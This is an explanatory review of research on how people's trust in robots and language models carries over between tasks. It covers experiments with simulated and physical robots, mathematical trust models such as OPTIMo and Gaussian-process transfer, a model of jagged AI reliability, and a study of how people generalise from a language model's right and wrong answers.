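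In the first study, 26 people began on a simulated spaceship orbiting Mars. They marked rocks and radiation zones on a map while a robot, modelled on the real PR2 robot, repaired damaged tubes when they told it to. After three minutes they moved to a warehouse with the same robot and ten new tasks. For each task, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it from 1 to 5, and chose whether to assign the task to the robot or do it themselves. A control group of 25 people rated the same tasks without having seen the robot work.

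Three of the warehouse tasks resembled tasks the robot had done on the spaceship: patrolling for open boxes, fixing broken equipment and closing boxes with a drill. Law and colleagues expected people who had worked with the robot to trust it more, especially with these three tasks. But the median trust rating across all ten tasks was 3.40 for people who had worked with the robot and 3.30 for people who hadn't, and the difference was not significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many tasks they assigned to the robot.

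The exception was fixing broken equipment. People who had seen the robot repair tubes gave it a median trust rating of 3.5 for this task, compared with 2 in the control group. Law and colleagues suggest this was because the robot on the spaceship extended a welder from its body, which people in the warehouse couldn't see.

One explanation for the lack of a wider effect was that people already expect robots to work. They would then learn nothing new from seeing the robot succeed, but seeing it fail should lower their trust. The second study tested this with 29 new participants, who met a robot the researchers called a prototype. During training, it misheard where to go, denied that a damaged tube was damaged, reported that its welder was stuck, and announced a repair it had already finished. In the warehouse, its median trust rating was 3.35, almost the same as for the other two groups. For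 fixing broken equipment, its rating was 3, still higher than the control group's 2.

People who had seen the robot struggle with a repair trusted it more with repairs than people who had never seen it work. This fits the idea that the first group mainly learned what the robot was equipped to do. In Soh and colleagues' household tasks, by contrast, participants could already see the robot's arm and wheels, and the demonstrations mostly showed how well it used them.

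### Why Law and colleagues found so little transfer

The change of setting is one possible reason. Law and colleagues suggest that people may assume a robot can do whatever is needed where they find it, because somebody presumably put it there for a purpose. Participants had good reason to assume this, because the researchers told them they had a robot teammate who could help with the warehouse tasks. That may have influenced them more than watching the robot fix tubes for three minutes.

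The faulty robot's problems were also limited. It made all its errors during training, recovered from each one, and then worked normally for the three-minute mission. The researchers asked about trust only in the warehouse, so it isn't clear whether the errors had lowered trust on the spaceship and created any distrust that could transfer.

The study could also easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 25 people in each group, a difference had to be around 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Soh and colleagues also had few participants, but they compared each person's ratings with their own earlier ones, which removes much of the variation between people. Averaging across ten warehouse tasks makes an effect even harder to detect. If working with the robot raised trust by 1.5 points for one task and not at all for the other nine,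 the average would rise by only 0.15.

That is roughly what happened, and we would expect this from Soh and colleagues' results if participants saw only one of the ten tasks as similar to repairing tubes. Law and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have shared their view of which tasks were alike. A researcher may think closing boxes with a drill is like welding because both use a tool, but a participant may not.

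In the third study, 52 online participants watched a video of the robot doing a warehouse task and then rated their trust in it to do a different one. They did this four times. For example, they watched it fix broken equipment and rated its ability to close boxes with a drill. At the end, they rated how similar the tasks in each pair were. People did not trust the robot more with tasks they considered similar to the ones they had watched.

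Law and colleagues then looked at each person separately. Trust rose as the tasks became more similar for 12 people, fell for 23, and showed no correlation with similarity for 17. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on individual factors that nobody has yet identified, and that designers may not be able to rely on any single factor to guide everyone's trust.

The data are too limited to establish this conclusion. Each person's correlation came from only four pairs of tasks, so many people would show a clear trend in one direction or the other by chance. If the 35 people with a trend had each been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 23 would occur about 9% of the time. People may well differ in how they generalise, but showing this would require many more ratings per person, ideally collected on two occasions to check whether each person showed the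 same trend both times.

The third study also did not collect ratings before the videos. Someone may trust a robot to stack boxes because stacking boxes seems easy, regardless of what they just watched. Soh and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring change in trust, so their finding on similarity remains the better evidence for tasks in one setting. Law and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a brief demonstration in one place has much effect on trust in another, but they don't rule out an effect.

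### A drone's skill and its appetite for risk

So far the question has been whether people think a robot can do a task. A robot can also disappoint its user by pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a passenger may be confident that a self-driving car can handle heavy traffic but worry that it will take risks to arrive sooner.

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied whether people's beliefs about a robot's capability and their beliefs about its intention carry over to new tasks separately. They had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. Software always chose where the drone went, but half the participants thought a robot was choosing and half thought another player was.

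In the first task, the drone searched for targets in one of two places, which could differ in weather and number of targets. Players could let the drone choose where to go or give up some points to make the choice themselves. The drone came in four versions. The two skilled versions always succeeded in clear weather and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The two unskilled versions succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. At each skill level, one version took risks to reach more targets and the other avoided risk.

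After five rounds, players went on to two new tasks without seeing any more results. Mapping required the same skill at taking photographs in bad weather, but the choice was between covering more ground and making a more accurate map. Fire-fighting involved the same choice between safe and risky options but required a different skill. If people hold separate beliefs about skill and risk, their view of the drone's skill should carry over better to mapping and their view of its risk-taking better to fire-fighting.

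The results from the 200 people who thought they were playing with a robot went in this direction. On a 0-to-100 scale, their ratings of the robot's capability differed by an average of 14 points between searching and mapping, and 17 between searching and fire-fighting. Their ratings of its risk-taking differed by 22 and 16 points, respectively. Ratings of overall trust changed by similar amounts for both tasks.

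Players carried their view of the drone's capability over to fire-fighting almost as fully as to mapping, even though they had no evidence of how well it fought fires. This suggests that they formed a general view of its capability and adjusted it only slightly for the new task.

Players were more likely to delegate when they thought the drone was capable and would take about as much risk as they would. A statistical model that included these beliefs explained their decisions better than one based on overall trust alone. The same may apply to household robots. Two owners who agree on how often a robot drops things may still disagree about letting it carry four plates at once to save a trip.

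Unlike Soh and colleagues, Xie and colleagues knew the drone's true success rates in the searching task because they had set them, so they could tell when players misjudged its ability. At the end, players chose which of four descriptions fitted their partner. Of those who had played with the unskilled, cautious robot, 22.5% described it as highly capable and cautious. Among players who thought the same software was a person, 52.5% did. Xie and colleagues suggest that the cautious version succeeded more often because it tended to choose safer options. A household robot that carried plastic cups and avoided glasses might seem more skilled than it is for the same reason.

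### A general impression of the robot

People may also carry over an impression of the robot that has little to do with any particular task. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that would help them decode a message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. For some students it consistently found useful cubes, and for others it found only one. During the students' turns, it also either followed them, dancing when they found a useful cube and lowering its head when they didn't, or ignored them.

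The students then tried nine abstract puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing shape in a pattern. Before they chose each answer, the dog walked to the one it recommended. The researchers told the students the dog was still learning, and it recommended the wrong answer on five of the nine puzzles. The researchers measured trust by how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog.

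Students whose robot dog had both searched badly and ignored them copied fewer wrong answers. If the dog had searched badly but paid attention to them, they copied about as many as students whose dog had searched well. In interviews, some said that the dog's social skills made it seem advanced, or that its mistakes were like their own.

Finding cubes has little to do with abstract puzzles, so perceived task similarity does not explain this result well. Students seem to have judged the dog as a whole, partly by its manner. The evidence isn't strong, because each group had about 20 people and the main contrast only just reached significance. The experiment found no difference between the competent dogs and the attentive but incompetent one, but this doesn't show that they had equal effects. Still, the experiment measured what people did as well as what they said, and its two tasks were much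 less alike than those in any of Soh and colleagues' pairs.

If people do judge a robot as a whole, the kinds of mistakes it makes might matter as well as the number. An owner may blame a bad gripper if the robot drops things three times, but may conclude that the whole robot is unreliable if it drops something, freezes and then puts an object in the wrong place. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested this idea with 54 people who each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot.

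The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding the piece. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each of the three failures once. After the first puzzle and after every failure, participants rated from 1 to 7 how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed.

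The first failure lowered average trust from 6.66 to 5.69. After that, trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the same failure repeated and people who saw different failures. Those who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second one, but this difference had disappeared by the third. According to the abstract, repeating the same failure did less damage to both trust and perceived intelligence, but the results don't support this for trust. Only six people saw each kind of failure repeated, so the study could have missed a real effect.

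The severity of the failure and the robot's response to it had clearer effects. Trust fell more after the misplaced piece and the missed grasp than after the freeze. For those two failures, trust was higher if the robot acknowledged the failure than if it continued silently. Tabatabaei and colleagues also argue that a severe failure damages trust more after a mild one, because people then expect only mild failures, but the statistical test for that combination was not significant.

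The experiment could not show whether people blamed one part of the robot, because the questions were about the robot as a whole. In Muir and Moray's control-room experiments, people who came to distrust one function of a component also distrusted its other functions, but their distrust did not spread to independent components. The researchers could have tested for the same pattern here by asking people who saw three missed grasps how far they trusted the robot to choose the right place for a piece. If they blamed the gripper, that rating should have stayed high.

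### Following a robot that has just failed

These experiments all took place in calm conditions, but Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, studied what people would do if they thought a building was on fire. Participants followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot took some of them into the wrong room first and drove around in circles.

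The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly minutes earlier.

The researchers also ran smaller tests with more obvious failures on another 16 people, bringing the total to 42. In some, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant it was broken. In others, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited with it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, so all five exceptions must have come from the smaller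 tests.

Guiding someone to a meeting room and guiding them out of a building are similar tasks, so Soh and colleagues' results suggest that distrust should transfer from one to the other. People who had seen the robot get lost may indeed have trusted it less but followed it anyway. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the experiment could not reveal any difference in trust between them.

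Following the robot may also have seemed the best option. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of getting out safely if she follows the robot and a 50% chance if she walks back through the smoke. She should follow the robot, even if she would have put its chances at 95% before it got lost. The decision to follow it towards a dark, blocked room is harder to defend, because people could see that something was wrong and most still did not leave the way they had come.

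Georgia Tech's account suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may hand over responsibility along with the decision. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The experiment's title uses the word "overtrust", but the result directly shows only over-reliance, because nobody recorded how likely each person thought the robot was to find a way out.

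### What ratings and behaviour can each show

Two online experiments in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) measured both and found that they did not always match. People chose whether to use a robot guide to get out of a virtual maze, then chose again for a second maze. In the first experiment, they could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. The main results cover people who used the robot in the first maze, where it led them straight out, took a long detour or stopped in the wrong place.

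When the robot had guided people well, 80% said they trusted it in the second round and 83% used it again. When it had guided them badly, only 40% said they trusted it, but 70% used it again. The difference in use was not significant, so researchers who recorded only people's choices would have seen little effect of the failure. From the trust ratings alone, they might have expected many more people to stop using the robot.

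Part of the explanation is that participants risked little money by using the robot. The researchers had told them that people typically earned about $1.00 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents on their own. Using the robot therefore earns more on average than working alone if the robot has more than a 50% chance of being good. Someone who puts the chance at 55% could sensibly use it and still say that she doesn't trust it. But many people weren't making this calculation. Of the twenty who used a robot that had failed them but didn't say they trusted it, twelve said they were curious.

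In the second experiment, the researchers described the maze as an emergency, similar to a burning building, in which participants had to get out within a minute to "survive". This time, bad guidance reduced both reported trust and use of the robot, by similar amounts. About half of the people the robot had guided badly used it again, compared with nearly everyone it had guided well.

Half of these people stopped using the robot, whereas all 26 people in the main experiment in the real building followed it. The virtual emergency posed no physical danger, but the robot's first failure could make participants lose the round, while in the building it only made them late for a survey. Participants in the maze also chose whether to use the robot before they set off, but those in the building had to decide while looking at smoke with the robot pointing the way. These differences make it difficult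 to attribute the contrast to danger alone.

Ratings are better than behaviour for showing what people have inferred from a demonstration, because researchers can ask about each task separately and compare the answers from before and after. But people can give a rating without thinking about what they would risk. Behaviour shows whether people act on what they inferred, though a choice shows only whether their trust is above or below the level they need to act. If an owner's trust in her robot falls from 95% to 75% and she needs only 70% to let it carry a plate, she will still let it carry the plate.

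To detect over-trust, researchers also need the robot's success rate on the second task. Manor and colleagues knew this rate because they scripted the dog to get four of the nine puzzles right. If they had also asked students to predict how many it would get right, a student who predicted seven would have over-trusted it by three puzzles, whether or not she copied its answers.

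## Mathematical models of how trust spreads between tasks

Researchers have built mathematical models that predict how much someone will trust a robot after seeing it work. In early models, each person had a single level of trust in the robot. Soh and colleagues instead used a separate level for each task, plus a rule for how evidence about one task affects trust in the robot on the others. With that rule, we can work out what happens to trust when people are wrong about which tasks are alike.

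### Trust as a single number

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced a well-known model called OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. It estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) tested it with data from 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. The supervisors could take over the steering at any time.

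The model first raises or lowers its estimate of the person's trust according to how well the drone is performing and whether its performance has just changed. It then adjusts the estimate to fit what the person did. If she took over the steering, for instance, the model raises the probability that her trust is low or has just dropped. It also uses the button presses she makes to report gaining or losing trust, and her ratings after each session.

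Xu fitted the model to each person separately. For one participant, three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each additional three seconds lowered it by 0.0089. When fitted to a person's first five sessions, the model predicted their trust ratings in the next five with a typical error of 0.16, or 0.12 if it updated only once per session. An older model that used similar information had an error of 0.32.

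OPTIMo's trust level can settle at a level other than the robot's success rate. With that participant's settings, gains and losses in trust balance when the drone performs well about 58% of the time. If performance were the only evidence, trust would climb towards 1 whether the drone performed well 75% or 95% of the time.

A single number also cannot express different levels of trust in different tasks. If a household robot drops a glass and its owner's trust falls from 0.75 to 0.65, the model has to lower her trust in its navigation by the same amount. Xu acknowledges this problem, noting that a robot's excellent record of tracking coastlines has little relevance when it later struggles to follow a road.

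Many later models still represented trust as a single number. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents trust as a probability distribution that shifts with the robot's record of successes and failures. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models trust in a robot that clears a table. Trust changes by different amounts depending on whether the robot handles a water bottle or a wine glass, but both events change the same overall rating. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as either high or low.

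The delivery model uses a single level of trust, but people can still rely on the robot more for simple tasks than for complex ones. For example, an owner can demand more certainty before handing over a wine glass than a plastic cup. However, the model cannot represent someone who loses trust in the robot's grip but still trusts its navigation.

People's trust ratings differ between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks. Their trust averaged 3.85 to 3.95 on three low-stakes tasks but 3.10 on drafting an email. This is some evidence against modelling trust as a single number. However, the students also wanted to approve the agent's actions much more for the email task than for the others, so the lower rating may partly reflect the consequences of sending a bad email rather than doubts about the agent's ability to write one.

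### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues treat trust as a function that assigns every task a value between 0 and 1. When someone watches the robot succeed or fail, the function's values can change, even for tasks she has never seen the robot do.

The first version of the model uses a Gaussian process, a statistical tool for learning an unknown function from a few observations. It assumes that a person has a rough idea of the robot's skill at each task. The model represents each skill as a positive or negative number and her uncertainty about it as a normal distribution. Her beliefs about different tasks are correlated, so learning how well the robot does one task can change what she believes about another.

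A prior mean and a kernel define her beliefs before she sees the robot work. The prior mean is how skilled she expects the robot to be at each task. The kernel determines how strongly her beliefs about any two tasks are correlated, so it represents perceived task similarity. It is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two tasks on a map that places similar tasks closer together. The kernel equals 1 for identical tasks, about 0.37 for tasks one unit apart, and about 0.02 for tasks two units apart.

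To make the map, Soh and colleagues started with the written description of each task, such as picking and placing a glass cup. They represented each word as a list of 50 numbers that reflects how people use it in ordinary text, and averaged the lists. The model then learned to compress this average into three dimensions so that its predictions matched participants' trust ratings. They didn't give the model the task categories, but the most accurate version's map placed the household robot's grasping tasks near each other and away from its navigation tasks.

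For a prior mean of zero, the model converts beliefs about skill into trust with the formula Φ(μ/√(v + s²)), where μ is the expected skill, v is the person's uncertainty about it, and s² is the amount of luck in a single attempt. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Trust is above 50% if the expected skill is positive, and greater uncertainty moves it closer to 50%.

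After each success or failure, the model updates the person's beliefs using Bayes' rule. A success raises her estimate of the robot's skill at that task, and a failure lowers it. Her estimates for other tasks move in the same direction, in proportion to how strongly her beliefs about them correlate with her beliefs about the task she saw. The exact updated beliefs no longer follow a normal distribution, so the model replaces them with the closest normal distribution before the next update.

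### What happens when people misjudge similarity

The following example uses invented numbers and is not from Soh and colleagues. An owner wants to know how well her robot lifts mugs and wine glasses. Before she sees it lift either, her estimate of each skill has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between the skills is ρ. She then watches it lift a mug and scores the attempt +1. The score equals the robot's mug-lifting skill plus noise with variance 1.

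Skill and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so she should attribute half of the score to skill. Her estimate of the robot's skill rises to 1/2 for mugs and ρ/2 for glasses, and the variance of her estimate for glasses falls to 1 − ρ²/2. If the robot succeeds with a glass whenever its skill plus noise of the same variance is above zero, her trust in it with a glass should be Φ((ρ/2)/√(2 − ρ²/2)).

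Now suppose she thinks the two tasks are very similar, with a correlation of 0.8, but the robot's skills at them have a correlation of only 0.2. This table compares how much she trusts the robot with wine glasses to how much trust the same evidence would warrant.

| What she has seen with mugs | Her trust with glasses | Warranted trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One score of +1 | 62% | 53% |
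| One score of −1 | 38% | 47% |
| Ten scores averaging +1 | 73% | 55% |

The warranted figure is how often robots with these skills would succeed with a glass after the same record with mugs. The owner over-trusts the robot by 9 points after one good attempt and, for the same reason, under-trusts it by 9 points after one bad attempt. If she needs to be 60% sure before she hands it a glass, one good attempt with a mug is enough to persuade her, although the warranted figure is only 53%.

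Watching the robot handle more mugs increases her error. After ten successful attempts, she over-trusts the robot with glasses by 18 points. She is also too sure of her estimate, because she thinks she has learned a lot about glasses. To correct the error, she needs to see the robot handle glasses, or learn that its skill with mugs is weak evidence of its skill with glasses.

A researcher who averaged over many owners could miss the problem. If half of them saw a score of +1 and half saw −1, their average trust would be 50%, which is also how often their robots would succeed. The researcher would have to separate the owners by what they had seen.

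People should generalise between tasks to the extent that the robot's performance on them is related, regardless of how similar the tasks look. If the correlation between the robot's skills were really 0.8, trust of 62% after one good attempt would be exactly right. An owner who thought the correlation was only 0.2 would then trust the robot too little after a success and too much after a failure.

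### Easy and difficult tasks

The kernel is symmetric, so the similarity between mugs and glasses is the same in either direction. But Soh and colleagues concluded from their experiment that trust transfers more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. They tried two ways to include this asymmetry in the model.

The first is to let the prior mean vary, so that people start with less trust in the robot for tasks that seem difficult. The second is to add what Soh and colleagues call pseudo-observations. The model starts as if the person had already seen the robot succeed at one imaginary task and fail at another, which affects her trust in the robot on nearby tasks. The model learns where to place the imaginary tasks from the ratings of all the people in its training data, so these tasks represent an average person's earlier experience.

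Different starting points make transfer asymmetrical, as another invented example shows. Suppose an owner estimates the robot's skill at +1 for an easy task and −1 for a hard one, with the same variances as before and a correlation of 0.8. She trusts it at 76% for the easy task and 24% for the hard one. If she sees it succeed at the hard task, her trust in it for the easy one rises 14 points, to 90%. If she sees it succeed at the easy task, her trust in it for the hard one rises only 5 points, to 29%, because that success surprises her less and so changes her beliefs less.

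The pattern reverses for failures. If the robot fails at the easy task, her trust in it for the hard one drops by 14 points, but if it fails at the hard task, her trust in it for the easy one drops by only 5. Soh and colleagues' experiment found only weak evidence of this reversal.

### Models that learn how people update

The Gaussian process assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they may not, so Soh and colleagues also trained a neural network to learn the updating rule from the data. The network compresses everything the person has seen the robot do into a list of numbers, and represents each task with another list. To predict trust in a task, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. After each demonstration, it revises the first list using learned rules for what to keep and what to discard.

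This approach is more flexible but harder to interpret, and it may need more data. As a compromise, the hybrid model keeps the Gaussian process and its Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network. The correction was sometimes large even when the Bayesian update was close to zero. Removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse.

Soh and colleagues take this as a sign that trust is not purely Bayesian. That may be true, but the correction might also have compensated for other flaws in the model. For example, if the map placed two tasks too far apart, a perfectly Bayesian person would seem to transfer too much trust between them.

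### How well the models predict trust

To test the models on unfamiliar tasks, Soh and colleagues trained each model on the ratings for eleven tasks and had it predict the ratings for the twelfth. They repeated this for every task. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household tasks | Driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Single number | 0.195 | 0.222 |
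| Gaussian process, same prior for every task | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with varying prior mean | 0.174 | 0.202 |
| Gaussian process with pseudo-observations | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid's errors were 20% lower than the single-number model's for household tasks and 27% lower for driving, but its predictions were still off by roughly one point on participants' seven-point scale. The single-number model updates trust after a success or failure much as OPTIMo does, but it leaves out the other evidence OPTIMo uses, such as when people take over, so the comparison does not show how OPTIMo itself would have performed.

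Soh and colleagues conclude that modelling transfer between tasks improves predictions. Their results support this, but similarity alone explains only part of the improvement. The Gaussian process with the same prior for every task can spread evidence according to similarity, but it cannot start with different levels of trust in easy and hard tasks. In tests on new people instead of new tasks, its error for driving was 0.208, the same as the single-number model's. Adding pseudo-observations reduced the error to 0.176.

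The tests also combined ratings from before and after the demonstrations. No trust had transferred when people gave the earlier ratings, so a model can predict those ratings well using only how difficult people consider each task. Measuring errors for the later ratings alone, or for the change in each rating, would have tested transfer more directly.

The data were also limited because each participant saw either two successes or two failures. The tests therefore don't show which model would best predict trust after mixed results, such as when a household robot's owner sees it succeed with three mugs and then drop a fourth.

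The models' predictions also depend on how they represent tasks. In one demonstration, Soh and colleagues gave a model the record of a robot that had successfully driven around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. The model predicted that a person would trust the robot at 0.86 to go to the table and 0.61 to pick up a banana, which seems plausible. But it also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon". That task's description resembles those of other navigation tasks, and the word lists contain no information about what is physically possible.

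Almost nobody would trust a household robot to reach the moon, so the model's prediction was wrong here. Even perfect predictions of people's trust would not show whether that trust was accurate, because Soh and colleagues trained the models only on people's ratings. A model could correctly predict that people would rate their trust in the robot to pick up a banana at 0.61, whether the robot actually succeeded 20% or 95% of the time.

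These models also cover only beliefs about what a robot can do. Xie and colleagues found with their simulated drone that people's decisions to delegate new tasks depend on both what they think the robot can do and what they think it is trying to do.

### A model of uneven reliability

The models so far describe people's trust and treat the machine as a source of successes and failures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) instead starts with the machine's uneven performance. AI is often called "jagged" when it does some tasks well but fails at others that look similar. Gans asks when people should use such a system if they cannot tell which tasks it will fail at.

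In the model, tasks lie along a line, and nearby tasks tend to have similar correct answers. The AI has the correct answers at some randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error is zero at those points and largest halfway between them, and wider gaps produce larger errors. A user gains 1 − e/q from using the AI on a task, where e is the expected squared error and q is how much error she can tolerate. She gains nothing if she doesn't use it.

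Gans compares the AI to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across the bridge is on the long spans. Weighted by distance, the average is 6.8 metres. In the same way, if a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line, most of them will fall in the AI's wide gaps. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap around her task is on average twice as wide as the average gap.

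This affects whether she should use the AI at all. The average error is one-sixth of the gap's width, or 0.33 in the short gaps and 1.33 in the long ones. With q equal to 1, she gains 0.67 per task in short gaps and loses 0.33 in long ones. If she uses the AI for everything, she loses an average of 0.13 per task. A benchmark that tested both kinds of gap equally often would have shown an average gain of 0.17.

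If she could tell which gap each task was in, she could use the AI only in the short gaps and gain an average of 0.13 per task. This illustrates the model's main result, that an AI that isn't worth using for everything can still be valuable to someone who knows where it is reliable.

How misleading a benchmark is depends on how its developers choose the tasks. If they selected tasks in the same proportions as users do, the benchmark would correctly show that using the AI for everything loses 0.13 per task.

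Improving the AI makes its errors smaller but does not necessarily make them more even. If it knew twice as many points, and every gap shrank in proportion, the gaps in the example would be 1 and 4 units long. Using the AI for everything would then gain 0.43 per task, but 80% of tasks would still fall in the long gaps, where the average error would still be four times as large as in the short ones. Developers could make the errors more even by working on the AI's weakest areas, and Gans shows that adding a known point in the middle of the longest gap helps users most.

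### Learning where the machine is reliable

Gans also considers a user who checks the AI's answers to learn where it is reliable. The user estimates the AI's error on each task with a Gaussian process, whose kernel represents which tasks the user thinks are alike. The update is the same as in the example with mugs and glasses, except that the user estimates the AI's error instead of its skill.

Gans proves that if she always checks the task she is least sure about, her greatest uncertainty about any task stays below 4s²γ/n once it has fallen to the level of noise in a single check. Here s² is that noise, n is the number of checks since her uncertainty fell to that level, and γ is the most she could have learned about the AI's errors from all her checks so far, given which tasks she thinks are alike. The more ways tasks can differ, and the more abruptly reliability changes between them, the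 faster γ grows and the more slowly the limit falls. For one moderately rough pattern of reliability, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in two ways, and about 32 times as many if they differ in eight.

Gans calls this a "speed limit" on learning, but the formula gives the most uncertainty that could remain, so she will learn at least this fast and might learn faster. Learning is still plausibly slow when tasks vary in many ways, because each check then gives her little information about most other tasks.

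The result also describes how confident she is, which may differ from how accurate she is. In a Gaussian process of this kind, her uncertainty depends on which tasks she checks and how similar she thinks they are, regardless of what the checks show. If she wrongly thinks many tasks are alike, she will become confident about all of them after a few checks. The owner who watched ten mugs became too sure about wine glasses in this way.

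Someone who generalises too little has the opposite problem. Gans describes a cautious user who checks the AI's work only on tasks she already considers safe to hand over, and who learns nothing from those checks about tasks that seem very different. If an upgrade improves the AI on those other tasks, she won't find out unless she tries them.

Gans assumes that upgrades never make the AI worse at anything, so the only downside of this caution is missed opportunities. If an upgrade could make the AI worse at some tasks, the user would have to recheck the tasks she already hands over.

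## Experiments on what people infer from a language model's right and wrong answers

Most of the robot experiments show what people came to expect of a machine but not whether those expectations were right, because the researchers scripted its performance or never measured how often it succeeded. Expectations are easier to check with language models because researchers can ask a model hundreds of questions, mark its answers, and compare the results with what people expected.

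Someone who sees a language model get a chemistry question wrong may then doubt what it says about metabolism but not what it says about sitcoms. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind such judgments the human generalisation function. The function takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly. It does the same job as the kernel and updating rule in Soh and colleagues' model of trust in robots, but it doesn't assume that people follow Bayes' rule.

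### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues paid people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests. One covers academic and professional subjects such as mathematics and law, and the other consists of tasks chosen because language models had done poorly on them. The researchers did not say which model had given the answers.

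In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and mostly used those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples.

BERT predicted fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81). The figure was 60% for a simpler model given only whether the first answer was right, and 69% for one also given whether both questions came from the same task. So people seem to generalise in regular ways that depend on what the questions say.

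However, the test was easier than a random sample would have been, because the researchers drew its 492 pairs only from the 1% that their model rated most likely to change beliefs and the 1% it rated least likely. BERT also predicted only whether a belief would change, not by how much.

Wrong answers seem to affect beliefs more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT's predicted chance of a change in belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the training data contained so many pairs that change beliefs, but the survey responses showed the same pattern. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colours was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

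### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show why these inferences matter. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before the multivariable kind. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

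A user who tries the first model may realise that it can only do arithmetic, use it only for that, and always get correct answers. If she tries the second model, she may conclude that it can do all three kinds of mathematics. If she then gives it ten questions of each kind, it will get 20 of the 30 right. Its accuracy on the questions she chose is therefore 67%, compared with 100% for the first, weaker model.

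Which model is better for her depends on how much a wrong answer harms her. The weaker model gives her 10 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger model gives her 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. If a correct answer gains her 1 and a wrong one loses her 1, she gains 10 from either model. If a wrong answer loses her 3, she still gains 10 with the weaker model but loses 10 with the stronger one. The weaker model is better for her only if a wrong answer loses her more than a correct one gains her, which means that her delegation threshold is above 50%.

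Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. They tested eight real models to see whether it happens in practice. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model after seeing one of its answers, then scored how well those beliefs matched the model's performance. The score rises when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about questions it gets wrong. A higher threshold gives more weight to the wrong answers. These are the results for five of the models at three of the thresholds.

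| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for questions the models can't answer.

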